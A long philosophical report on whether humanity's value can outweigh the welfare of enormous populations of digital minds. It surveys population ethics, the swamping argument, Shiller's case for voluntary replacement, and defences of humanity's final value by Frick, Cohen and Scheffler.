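# Whether the value of human nature can outweigh the welfare of vast numbers of digital minds

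## The question and the terms needed to state it

The value of human nature, as some philosophers understand it, is a value that humanity's existence has for its own sake, beyond how well individual people's lives go. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has welfare of its own. It might be an AI that people designed or an emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Nobody knows whether such minds will exist. If they do, there could be a great many of them with very good lives, which raises the question of whether enough digital welfare could count for more than humanity's existence. This question belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different individuals, or different numbers of them, exist.

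The question is which of two futures is better, and whether anyone should choose the second. In the first, humans continue to live well. In the second, humans have died out because each generation had fewer children than the last, without anyone being killed or coerced. The resources they would have used now support digital minds, whose lives contain far more welfare than the human future would have.

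The peaceful ending matters because mass killing would be monstrous on almost any view and would obscure the point in dispute. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides positions on human extinction into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, so a painless and voluntary extinction would not be bad. On a further-loss view, extinction also involves a loss beyond how it happens, so only people who hold this view have something to weigh against the digital minds' welfare.

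Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave the question its present form in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They argued that total well-being would in the long run be much greater in a world populated by digital "super-beneficiaries", beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They favour an arrangement in which both populations flourish, and did not recommend replacing humanity. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, cites Derek Shiller, who concluded in 2017 that humans should bring about their own extinction to free resources for artificial lives much better than theirs.

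Some critics think the choice is already a practical one. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest commentary in AI Frontiers, repeats an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. The commentary cites no survey to support the estimate. It argues more carefully that the question matters even if nobody wants extinction, because a developer who cares enough about potential digital welfare may accept a higher risk of human extinction to keep that welfare possible.

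### Welfare and the total view

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for whoever lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship, and the disagreement affects which machines could have welfare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) allows for digital minds with strong desires and few or no conscious experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) counts only minds that have experiences.

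Digital minds are also hard to count. A single AI system can fill many roles across a lot of hardware, and it may be unclear whether that makes one subject or thousands. Caviola and Saad avoided this problem by asking experts how many years after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a thousand humans, a million, a billion and a trillion. They also list factors that could limit the total. Energy might run short, or welfare might depend on clock time rather than experienced time, in which case running a mind a thousand times faster would give it no more welfare per year.

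An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. On the simplest axiology, the total view, one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare. For a population of *N* individuals with average welfare *Q*, the total is *N* × *Q*. This total doesn't depend on who the individuals are or whether their minds run on neurons or silicon.

Suppose ten billion people have superb lives, each at welfare level 100, for a total of 10^12. A population whose lives are barely worth living, at level 0.01, has a higher total once it has more than 10^14 members, so on the total view it is the better population. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Repugnant Conclusion*, state it as the claim that for any population of people with very high welfare, there is a better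 one in which everyone's welfare is very low, other things being equal. Parfit found this unacceptable, and many philosophers agree. But the entry explains that avoiding it has proved surprisingly hard, because the theories that do so tend to have other implications that are just as hard to accept. It also notes that the problem arises not only for utilitarians but for any theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

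Replacing humans with digital minds resembles Parfit's case in that a large enough number of lives can produce the greater total welfare. The quality of the lives may be quite different, though. People recoil from Parfit's case because nobody in that world has a life that is much good. Digital lives might be better than the best human ones, and if so, someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion because it sacrifices quality can't object to replacement on the same ground. The two cases could converge, however, if making a mind larger increases its welfare by a smaller proportion than the resources it needs. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the greatest total would then come from building vast numbers of tiny minds.

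### What has the value

Anyone who prefers the human future despite its smaller total welfare needs a reason other than the total. The usual reason is that human nature has final value, meaning value for its own sake and not for what it brings about (this report uses "intrinsic value" in the same sense). But "the value of human nature" could refer to the final value of at least three different things, and the differences between them matter when the number of digital minds is large.

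**The continued existence of humanity.** In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts two explanations of why extinction would be so bad. The first is that it would prevent an enormous number of flourishing lives. This explanation gives humans no advantage over digital minds, who could live such lives instead. The second is that humanity is an existing thing of value, which people have reason to conserve as they would other valuable things. On this second explanation, the value belongs to humanity as a whole. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlasts each of its trees as long as new ones keep growing. Someone who cherishes a forest wants it to go on existing but need not want a second forest, or one twice the size. Similarly, this kind of value presumably does not double when the human population doubles.

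**The characteristically human form of life** is reasoning, talking, making art, doing science and caring for one another in roughly the way humans do. Finneron-Burns distinguishes it from the survival of the species with a thought experiment called the Stupid Virus, in which a virus spreads across the Earth and destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but most of what people prized about it is gone.

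Her other case runs the opposite way. All humans upload their minds to machines, which continue science and culture and also have emotions. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice*, would extend the word to new kinds of moral agent, so both could say that humanity has survived. Finneron-Burns thinks it has ended, because she takes humanity to be human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She accepts that anyone who insists on the bodies must explain why they matter. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may matter to us that members of our own species are the ones who reason, create culture and flourish, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. If digital minds could carry on the human form of life, its value would be present in both futures and would give no reason to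 prefer either.

The philosopher Theunissen locates **the worth of each human being** in our capacity to be good for ourselves. We have ends that give our lives meaning, so we can lead lives that are valuable to us. Each person has this worth, so there is more of it when there are more people. A digital mind with ends of its own would seem to have it too. This worth may be an excellent reason not to mistreat anybody, but it does little to explain why a future with humans would be better than one with more minds and no humans. The value to be weighed against digital welfare therefore has to come from humanity's existence or from the human form of life.

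### The swamping argument

Call that value *H*, and measure it in units of one happy human life. Let each digital life add an amount *w*, and let there be *n* digital lives. Together they add *nw*, which exceeds *H* as soon as

*n* > *H*/*w*.

The swamping argument is that for any finite *H* and any positive *w*, *nw* exceeds *H* once *n* is large enough. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to think that *n* and *w* could both be very large, but they do not state the argument in these terms, since their conclusion is about total well-being and leaves open whether anything else has value.

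Suppose that *H* is worth 10^15 happy lives. That is a generous figure, more than 100,000 times the welfare of everyone now alive, even if all of them are happy. Suppose also that 10^20 digital lives exist, each as good as a happy human one, so that *w* = 1. Digital welfare equals *H* at 10^15 lives, and at 10^20 it is 100,000 times as large. The human future would also contain some welfare, but a trillion happy human lives would raise the number of digital lives needed to match it by only 0.1 percent. Even if each digital life were worth only a ten-thousandth of a happy human life, the digital total would still be ten times *H*.

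Both figures are assumptions. No one has measured *H*, and a defender of human nature could reply that it is worth 10^25 happy lives. That would be enough to outweigh the digital minds in this comparison, but a larger *n* would reverse the result. In practice, matter and energy limit *n*, so a finite *H* could still outweigh the welfare of as many digital minds as could exist. But that would depend on how much computer hardware the universe can support, which is an odd thing for the value of humanity to depend on.

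The argument rests on four assumptions, and the main replies differ in which one they reject.

1. *H* is finite relative to *w*, so that some number of digital lives adds up to as much value as human nature has. Philosophers who give human nature lexical priority deny this and hold that it is better than any amount of digital welfare.
2. Digital welfare adds without limit: the last of the 10^20 lives contributes as much as the first, and the total never levels off. On bounded-value theories it does level off, and if the ceiling is lower than *H*, further lives cannot close the gap. Those who give priority to worse-off groups reject the equal contributions instead, since they count each further gain to an already thriving digital population for less, even if the sum has no ceiling.
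3. The two values are comparable, so that one future is better than the other or they are equally good. If the values are incommensurable, neither future is better and they are not equally good either.
4. The better outcome is the one to choose. Someone can accept all the arithmetic, and agree that the digital future is better, while holding that people may still refuse to bring it about, or even must refuse.

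Rejecting any one of these blocks the conclusion. But rejecting the fourth does not change the ranking of the two futures, so anyone who finds it incredible that the world without humans is *better* will want to reject one of the others.

Several of these arguments are already familiar in population ethics. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) describes ways to avoid Parfit's result, including giving additional people decreasing marginal value, holding that some high-quality lives contain more welfare than any number of poor ones, and appealing to values such as equality and desert. According to the entry, theories built on these ideas often avoid the result but have other counterintuitive conclusions. They would probably have such conclusions when applied to digital minds too.

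### Creating digital minds and sharing with them

The 10^20 digital lives discussed so far are merely possible. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish whether to create super-beneficiaries from how to treat them once they exist, and the two questions can have different answers.

If no digital minds exist yet and nobody makes any, no one has missed out. Person-affecting views appeal to this point, and Jan Narveson summed them up in the slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, no one has a moral reason to create the 10^20 lives, however good they would be, and if creating them would harm existing people, there is a duty not to. The strict version also implies that no one has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it for such consequences. A milder version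 gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. In the running example, each of the roughly eight billion people alive would have to count for more than ten billion digital minds before the ranking changed.

Once digital minds exist, these doubts no longer apply, because withholding resources from them leaves someone who exists worse off. On a simple utilitarian view, humans should then give them all their resources and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. Many other moral theories include no such duty. Deontological theories, which put duties and rights before results, often treat giving away one's own possessions as more than duty requires, and often forbid taking other people's.

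Ordinary egalitarian principles still cause trouble. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a tax-funded universal basic income for people who have lost their jobs to AI. If digital minds have an equal claim to this income and multiply quickly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. To prevent this, a government would have to favour humans over minds with at least equal moral status, limit how fast digital minds reproduce, or do both.

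The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats the prospect of such claims as a reason not to create beings who could make them. He writes about "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being than humans have. If humans would owe posthumans nearly everything once they existed, then humans have a reason, at least from their own point of view, not to create them. A person-affecting version of this reasoning works best when the humans who would lose out are already alive. If the losses fall on a later generation, the decision to create digital minds will probably also change which humans are born, and the humans who are born cannot say that they would have been better off had the decision gone the other way.

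## The case that digital welfare outweighs human nature

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more well-being from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If the right act is always the one that produces the most total well-being, as many utilitarians hold, then everyone else should give up everything for it. Nozick found this unacceptable and offered the monster as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think people might one day build something like the monster.

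In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) doubted that anyone could imagine Nozick's utility monster. For its gains to outweigh the near-starvation of several billion people, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the best life anyone knows. The gap between its life and ours would resemble the gap between ours and an oyster's. But Parfit called the vast population in the Repugnant Conclusion "another Utility Monster", and this one is easy to imagine because it consists of very many lives that are each barely worth living. He thought limited resources would prevent anyone from maximising happiness in this way, but he regarded that as a merely technical obstacle. Digital minds might remove it, and their lives could also be good.

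Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* offers another defense of utilitarianism against Nozick's utility monster. Chappell suggests that a single individual's well-being may have an upper limit. If so, people who try to imagine the monster actually imagine a being that can get only a little happier, and they rightly think it wrong to sacrifice everyone for that. Chappell then changes the example so that the monster starts out in agony and cannot die. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. In this case, giving the monster all the unclaimed resources seems right, even though one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's.

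This makes the general idea of outweighing less absurd, but it adds little to the case that the welfare of thriving digital minds outweighs human nature. One explanation Chappell offers for the different reactions is that benefits matter more when they go to someone who is badly off, and the minds that would replace humanity are supposed to be very well off.

### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

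Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Four of them depend little on which theory of well-being is correct.

The simplest way for digital minds to reach a large total of welfare is reproduction. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly and almost at once, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. A post for the research consultancy Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that copying would make digital minds numerous without making them super-beneficiaries, which Shulman and Bostrom define by their efficiency at turning resources into well-being. The objection is right about the definition, but it matters less here because large numbers are enough to produce a large total.

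Digital minds might also be cheaper to keep alive. They would need no food or housing and would not age or fall ill. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, that energy would support 120 times as much life in digital form. Shulman and Bostrom use these figures only as an illustration, and, as the Arb Research post points out, they give little evidence about relative costs beyond the falling price of hardware.

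Speed is another advantage. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. They argue that a mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year gains a thousand years' worth of life. But Chappell thinks it would be irrational to give up fifty more good years for a gamble with equal chances of a hundred good years and instant death. This suggests that a hundred years are less than twice as good as fifty for the person who lives them, perhaps because the projects that matter most fit into a normal lifespan. If so, a very fast mind gains less than its subjective years suggest, and the hardware would do more good running many slower minds.

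The last path in this group is the size of the mind. If welfare grows faster than the resources a mind needs as it gets bigger, a few giant minds make the best use of resources. If it grows more slowly, many tiny minds do. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were best. Even then, the human brain would probably not be the best design, since much of the cortex processes detailed visual information and blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people. Shulman and Bostrom concede that the coincidence would be less surprising if the concept of well-being is anchored in human experience or human nature.

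Two of the paths matter most to hedonists, who think that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Humans evolved to feel pleasures that motivated reproduction, and to tire of most of them with repetition. A designer could leave out the boredom and much of the pain, so a digital mind would spend far more of its time happy. Shulman and Bostrom call this hedonic skew. People might alter human brains in the same way, but that would probably be more expensive and might destroy features of human nature that we value.

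The second possibility for hedonists, hedonic range, is more speculative. Digital minds might feel pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter offers a comparable gain. Natural selection therefore favoured extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, and an engineer could correct the imbalance. The Arb Research post questions this possibility because it is hard to explain what makes one individual's pleasure more intense than another's. On the explanation its author favours, every mind capable of pleasure has the same maximum intensity.

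If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the easiest way to create a lot of it is to build minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. These minds needn't be conscious if a preference is just whatever best explains goal-directed behaviour. Some philosophers count only reasonable preferences, or only those that a person endorses on reflection. A designer could meet these conditions by giving digital minds a desire for love, knowledge and achievement, and then satisfying it in virtual reality using few resources.

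The argument is weaker for the alternative, which is to build minds with superhumanly strong preferences. In standard decision theory, a utility function *u* and any rescaled version *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, describe the same choices. The function measures how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another, but not whether its preferences are stronger than another agent's. Comparing agents requires a further rule. Rules that weight all agents equally mostly exclude super-strong preferences, but they might also give a digital thermostat the same weight as a person. Shulman and Bostrom find this unsatisfactory, but they do not supply a rule that would make superhuman strength possible.

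Finally, objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A digital mind might know more than any human, keep up more deep friendships, or begin life with perfect moral motivation. On a related Aristotelian view, a being does well by exercising the capacities characteristic of its kind. Digital minds could do this too, but Shulman and Bostrom admit it is unclear what radically superhuman flourishing would be. A good life may also need a balance of different goods, and a mind built to excel at one of them could have little of the rest.

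Shulman and Bostrom call the combined case "fairly robust", since it survives if some of the paths fail. But all nine paths presuppose that digital minds can have welfare, so they are not independent, and they all fail if that assumption is false.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't avoid the problem, because humans could lose out even if nobody violated anyone's rights. For example, digital minds could compete with humans for a basic income. If they have one vote each and greatly outnumber humans, ordinary democratic principles entitle them to control taxation and property law. Some digital minds might also have higher moral status than humans. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that the same suffering matters more in a being with higher status, which depends on its psychological capacities and potential. The interests of a being with superhuman status, which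 Shulman and Bostrom call a super-patient, could then count for more than ours even if they were no stronger.

Kagan's view is controversial. The blog post *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers the possibility that humans are equals because they all exceed some threshold. If so, a being far above the threshold might be our equal rather than our superior. But even as equals, humans would have little protection if digital minds outnumbered them billions to one.

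Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a wide range of popular theories of well-being, resources will eventually produce vastly more welfare in digital minds than in humans, and that the concerns of such minds might then morally outweigh ours when the two conflict. On views that treat creating good lives as very important, never creating these minds would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of the future's value. Shulman and Bostrom do not commit themselves to those views or endorse the simple utilitarian duty to hand everything over to digital minds. They favour a compromise that would leave humans a tiny share of enormously greater resources.

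### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction once people can design artificial creatures that would have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom later stopped short of that conclusion. Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.

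Shiller's main moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should make a fairly small sacrifice when it would make future generations much better off, even if it changes who will exist. He supports it with a principle that more people already accept, which he calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. On this principle, it is wrong to benefit ourselves in ways that harm future generations far more than they help us, for instance by continuing to heat the planet for economic gain, even if the people who suffer would not have existed otherwise. Shiller argues that there is no good way to accept this second principle while rejecting the first.

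Someone might object that doing harm is worse than failing to help. Shiller thinks this distinction gets much of its appeal from a different one, between intending a bad result and merely foreseeing it, and neither principle depends on anyone's intentions. Another objection is that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but permissible not to raise it. That makes sense if the same people will exist whatever we do. But when our choice determines who will exist, a bad choice brings about a worse-off group in place of a better-off one, without lowering anyone's well-being. So a duty not to harm future generations must be a duty not to choose lower overall well-being over higher, and Shiller sees no reason that duty should apply only when we are the ones making things worse. He adds that most large policies have good and bad effects in the distant future. If only the bad effects counted, many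 policies that do more good than harm would be forbidden.

He opposes forcing replacement on anyone and does not want anyone to commit suicide. People would keep the right to have children, but they would have artificial successors instead, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether replacement is a moral obligation or only the "good and decent thing" to do.

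Shiller considers the objection that human lives are good partly because of our imperfections, since overcoming obstacles gives life depth. He replies that artificial creatures can have imperfections too, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans already had just the right amount of misery. He also considers the suggestion that we should improve humans instead of replacing them. He answers that starting from scratch will probably be easier than fixing bodies and brains that were not made to be easily repaired, and that even perfected humans would need food and space.

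The third objection is that humanity adds to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be more diverse than humans for the same resources, and that a world with fewer humans could return more land to nature. He also questions whether it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He allows that a "token number" of humans could remain in small communities, and says that if preserving a species has any value in itself, it is unlikely to require more than that.

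This last concession is more significant than it looks, because humanity would not be extinct in a world with a token human population. The requirement that we sacrifice little also raises a problem. Shiller thinks the last generations could live comfortably, in the company of one another and their artificial successors. But if humanity's existence has great final value, its end is a great loss however comfortable everyone is. Either that loss counts as a sacrifice, and the principle may not apply, or the principle leaves out something important.

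### Replacing one human at a time

The philosopher Frank Hong reconstructs the case for replacement as a series of small changes. He wants humanity to survive, and he asks which theories could resist the argument if only welfare has value.

Suppose a happy human has a welfare of 1, and the same resources could sustain ten super-beneficiaries with a welfare of 100 each. Under Hong's principle of Beneficent Replacement, swapping one happy human for ten such beings makes the population better if everyone else stays the same. Now suppose a world uses all its resources to support 100 humans. After one swap, it contains 99 humans and 10 super-beneficiaries, and is better according to the principle. A second swap improves it again, and after a hundred there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If each swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final world is better than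 the original and every mixture in between.

Under the total view, each swap is an improvement because it removes 1 unit of welfare and adds 1,000. Each swap is also an improvement under the average view, which ranks populations by average welfare. The average starts at 1, rises to about 10 after the first swap (1,099 units among 109 individuals) and keeps rising until it reaches 100 when the last human is gone.

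Prioritarianism also favors the swap, even though it gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Prioritarians do this by adding up a function of welfare that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. A human with a welfare of 1 then counts for 1, and a super-beneficiary with a welfare of 100 counts for only 10. But each swap replaces one human with ten super-beneficiaries, so the total still rises from 1 to 100. Even a prioritarian who gave no weight to welfare above the highest human level would have to accept the swap, because ten beings at that level are better than one.

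On critical-level views, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some critical level *c*. A human contributes 1 − *c*, and ten super-beneficiaries contribute 10 × (100 − *c*), or 1,000 − 10*c*. The swap therefore changes the value of the world by

(1,000 − 10*c*) − (1 − *c*) = 999 − 9*c*,

which is positive whenever *c* is below 111. Someone could reject the swap by setting the critical level higher than that, above the welfare of the super-beneficiaries themselves. But then every happy human life would make the world worse, and the best population would be no population at all. The strictest person-affecting views do reject the swap, since it makes no individual better off, and Hong's own theory escapes by giving priority to worse-off groups.

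A value outside welfare would also change the result, though maybe by less than defenders of humanity would like. Suppose that humanity's existence is worth *H*, and that a single human is enough to preserve it. The first 99 swaps don't affect *H*, so it gives no reason to object to them. Only the last swap destroys it, and on the total view that swap is an improvement only if *H* is less than 999. The original all-human world is better than the all-digital one only if *H* exceeds 99,900, and the gap between the two thresholds grows with the population. A real human population would need many members to survive, but the pattern would be similar. It would take a much smaller *H* to justify keeping the last humans than to justify using all the world's resources for human lives.

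### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting the principles

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) argue that ordinary principles threaten humanity's priority when combined with scientific claims that are not unreasonable. If they are right, the threat does not depend on views that only population ethicists hold.

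One of the principles is that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. If each insect has at least a millionth of the average human's capacity, the world's roughly 10^19 insects would together have at least the capacity of 10^13 humans, more than a thousand times the number now alive. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why it would then be disproportionate to raze London to prevent the deaths of all the insects and other animals that die there.

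Many deontologists and contract theorists face the same problem as utilitarians, because they believe that any being with at least human-level capacities for conscious practical deliberation deserves at least equal rights. If many AI systems soon have those capacities, and their interests conflict with ours, humans could lose a great deal. The problem also arises for people who place humans above other animals because of our reason, emotional depth or art. An AI might surpass us in all of these, and perhaps humans would then have a duty to create such beings and let them replace us.

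Jeff Sebo, whose book is one of the three, thinks that humans may eventually have a duty to devote most of their resources to nonhumans, but for now he recommends policies that benefit both. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wonder whether his principles justify this moderate position. As far as they can tell, those principles would allow a future in which humans live modestly as janitors on a planet covered in server farms. The servers would have a 1 percent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds, which gives an expected number of one trillion.

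Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that common principles lead in this direction, but disagree about how to respond. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify the principles. Their essay endorses neither response.

The best reason to accept that digital welfare outweighs human nature is that we are judging our own case. It is suspiciously convenient to believe that a threshold of moral status separates us from every other animal, but that there is no higher threshold an AI could cross. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Our moral intuitions also developed in a world without digital minds, so they may be as unreliable here as our intuitions about throwing rocks are for photons near a black hole.

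On the other side, people believe the principles largely because they give the right answers in familiar cases, most of which involve humans with roughly similar capacities. Someone can reasonably reject the principle that concern is always proportional to the capacity for pleasure and pain if they are more confident that humanity should not give way to a server farm. Distrust of intuitions does not settle the matter, since the principles rest on intuitions too.

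Shiller allows that readers may take his argument as proof that one of its assumptions is false, but he thinks they should then say which one. They could deny that anyone can create artificial minds or know that they have done so. He considers this reasonable, but it leaves the moral question unanswered, and its plausibility could change as people learn more about minds. They could deny that we owe much to future generations, but few people do. Or they could hold that humans have a value that artificial creatures cannot replace. The only obvious source of such value Shiller can find is our naturalness, meaning that undirected natural forces produced us, and he thinks it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue.

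## What kind of value human nature is said to have

Shiller looked for something in humans that artificial creatures could not replace, and found only our naturalness. Some other philosophers think humanity as a whole is worth preserving, and others think we have reason to keep valuable things even when we could have better ones. Neither claim needs a religious premise.

Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which humans die out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Further-loss theorists see something bad in Being Extinct, while equivalence theorists don't. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be an improvement, although most would condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

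Anyone who values humanity for its own sake holds a further-loss view, but so does a supporter of the total view, at least while only humans could live the happy lives that extinction would prevent. Torres notes that some further-loss views count as pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means our species alone. Further-loss theorists can also disagree about how great the loss would be, and any comparison with an enormous amount of digital welfare depends on its size.

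### Keeping a valuable thing in existence

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has final value, and trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value. Frick likens humanity to natural wonders and great works of art. Many people also think the loss of an animal species is regrettable apart from any harm to individual animals. It would be strange if species had this kind of value but humanity, with its language, morality, art and science, did not.

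On this account, the value belongs to humanity as a whole and is impersonal, so the loss of humanity would be bad even if nobody were left to mind. People should preserve humanity, on this view, but they need not create as many humans as possible. Someone can therefore accept the account along with the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person to the world in itself makes the world neither better nor worse.

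Frick also discusses an objection to that intuition from the philosopher John Broome, who calls neutrality "greedy". Suppose that adding a happy person makes a world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. If we add that person and also make someone else slightly worse off, the result may still not be worse than the original world, so a supposedly neutral addition has cancelled out something bad. This could be a problem for a defender of humanity who uses neutrality to set digital welfare aside, because if creating digital minds is neutral in the same way, it might cancel out the loss of humanity too.

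In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. A Cohenian conservative would refuse to let a museum scrape the paint off an old canvas and use it to make a slightly better picture. She can accept that the new picture would be better, because she values the old one as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it.

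Cohen describes a second way of valuing things, which depends on a person's special relation to them. A family may treasure a house that a buyer would see as ordinary. He also considers, more briefly, the idea that we must accept some things as given and not try to reshape everything to suit ourselves. Cohen's argument is about valuable things in general, but Mogensen lists him with Frick among those who support treating humanity as something to conserve.

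If humanity is valuable as the particular thing it is, a digital mind could recognise a reason to preserve it just as a human could. The second kind of valuing depends on the valuer's own relation to humanity, which humans have because they belong to it and have their histories and families in it. A reason that comes from this relation is held from a human standpoint, and a digital mind might not share it.

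The philosopher Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong our species are partial in this way and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He allows that there may also be impartial reasons, but is reasonably confident that these will eventually favor hastening our extinction, which would leave our descendants with a difficult and perhaps tragic conflict. If Handfield is right, a defender of humanity can't rely on impersonal value alone.

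### Wanting what we value to last

Samuel Scheffler thinks there is almost a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. It would be hard to believe someone who claimed to value a friendship but did not care whether it ended tomorrow. In a passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler points out that much of what we value consists in human activity or depends on it, including singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, all of which would disappear if humans did.

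The value in question belongs to human practices and relationships, and the argument is meant for people who already care about them. It gives no reason for a digital mind that has never cared about human singing to start caring about it. It also leaves open whether a digital choir would be an adequate substitute for a human one.

Scheffler's other argument uses a doomsday scenario. Suppose you learn that you will live out a normal life, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that many of your activities would come to seem pointless, even though your own life would be no shorter. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in a specific sense. Humanity's imminent disappearance would do more to undermine our ability to treat other things as mattering than our own deaths would, though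 he doesn't deny that people are terrified of dying.

Part of this loss is a loss of welfare. Torres suggests that knowing that our species is ending could cause despair that no ordinary catastrophe would, and an equivalence theorist can count that despair as part of Going Extinct. But it would affect only the people alive at the time. Even if it ruined eight billion lives, the 10^20 happy digital lives in the running example would contain more than ten billion times the welfare lost.

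It is also unclear whether the last humans would despair. In Scheffler's doomsday scenario nobody is left to continue anything, whereas after a peaceful replacement digital minds might carry on with physics and music. Some people would find this comforting, and others would find it worse than nobody carrying on at all. We cannot infer from Scheffler's scenario which reaction would be more common or more reasonable.

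### Whether digital minds could carry the value on

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, claim that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They adopt the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that something is important to the extent that it contributes to the total intrinsic value of its domain. Life on Earth has intrinsic value, and if nothing elsewhere does, it accounts for all the value in the universe. If humans are also far more valuable than other sentient life on Earth, they collectively have the greatest cosmic significance.

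This value is impersonal, but the argument doesn't show that it is absolute. What it establishes is that humans account for most of the value there is, and that can change. If humanity's existence is worth *H* and digital welfare is worth *nw*, humanity's share of the two is

*H*/(*H* + *nw*).

The share is 100 percent with no digital minds, but about 0.001 percent with the earlier figures of 10^15 for *H* and 10^20 for *nw*. So the reasoning that makes us cosmically significant now would make digital minds far more significant than us later.

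Lavazza and Vilaça want humanity to survive, but they propose digital successors as a fallback in case climate change or incurable viruses make extinction unavoidable. They imagine humanoid robots that take on the memories and character of particular people, as the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* learns to imitate a sick girl. An algorithm would choose which human traits to pass on. Conscious successors might build a better society than ours. Successors without consciousness would preserve only part of humanity's value, though they might behave morally and could try to restart biological life.

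Erler's commentary on this proposal, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, questions whether unconscious successors would preserve much. He asks how many of us would want to live longer if we spent the extra years like sleepwalkers, playing the piano brilliantly but unaware of doing it. He also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer to notice. Such a world would probably not have much value.

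Erler finds conscious successors much more promising than unconscious ones because they could preserve at least a good deal of what is valuable about our existence. If psychological continuity is enough for a person to survive, some individuals might even outlive humanity in digital form. Conscious successors matter most here because the case for replacing humanity usually assumes that digital minds have good experiences.

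But consciousness may not be the right test. In an interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen suggests that any being with real desires can arguably benefit or be harmed, and that desires may not require experience. He also discusses David Chalmers's "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious and intelligent but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Mogensen thinks it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. These arguments leave Erler's doubt about unconscious successors mostly intact. The Vulcans are conscious, so the example shows at most that a being can matter without feelings. And a reason not to kill a being isn't yet a reason to think that a world full of such beings would be as good as ours.

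Like Bostrom and Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define "human" in a way that could include digital successors, as long as these have at least comparable moral status. Torres observes that two people can agree that we should avoid human extinction while one works to create the posthumans the other wants to prevent.

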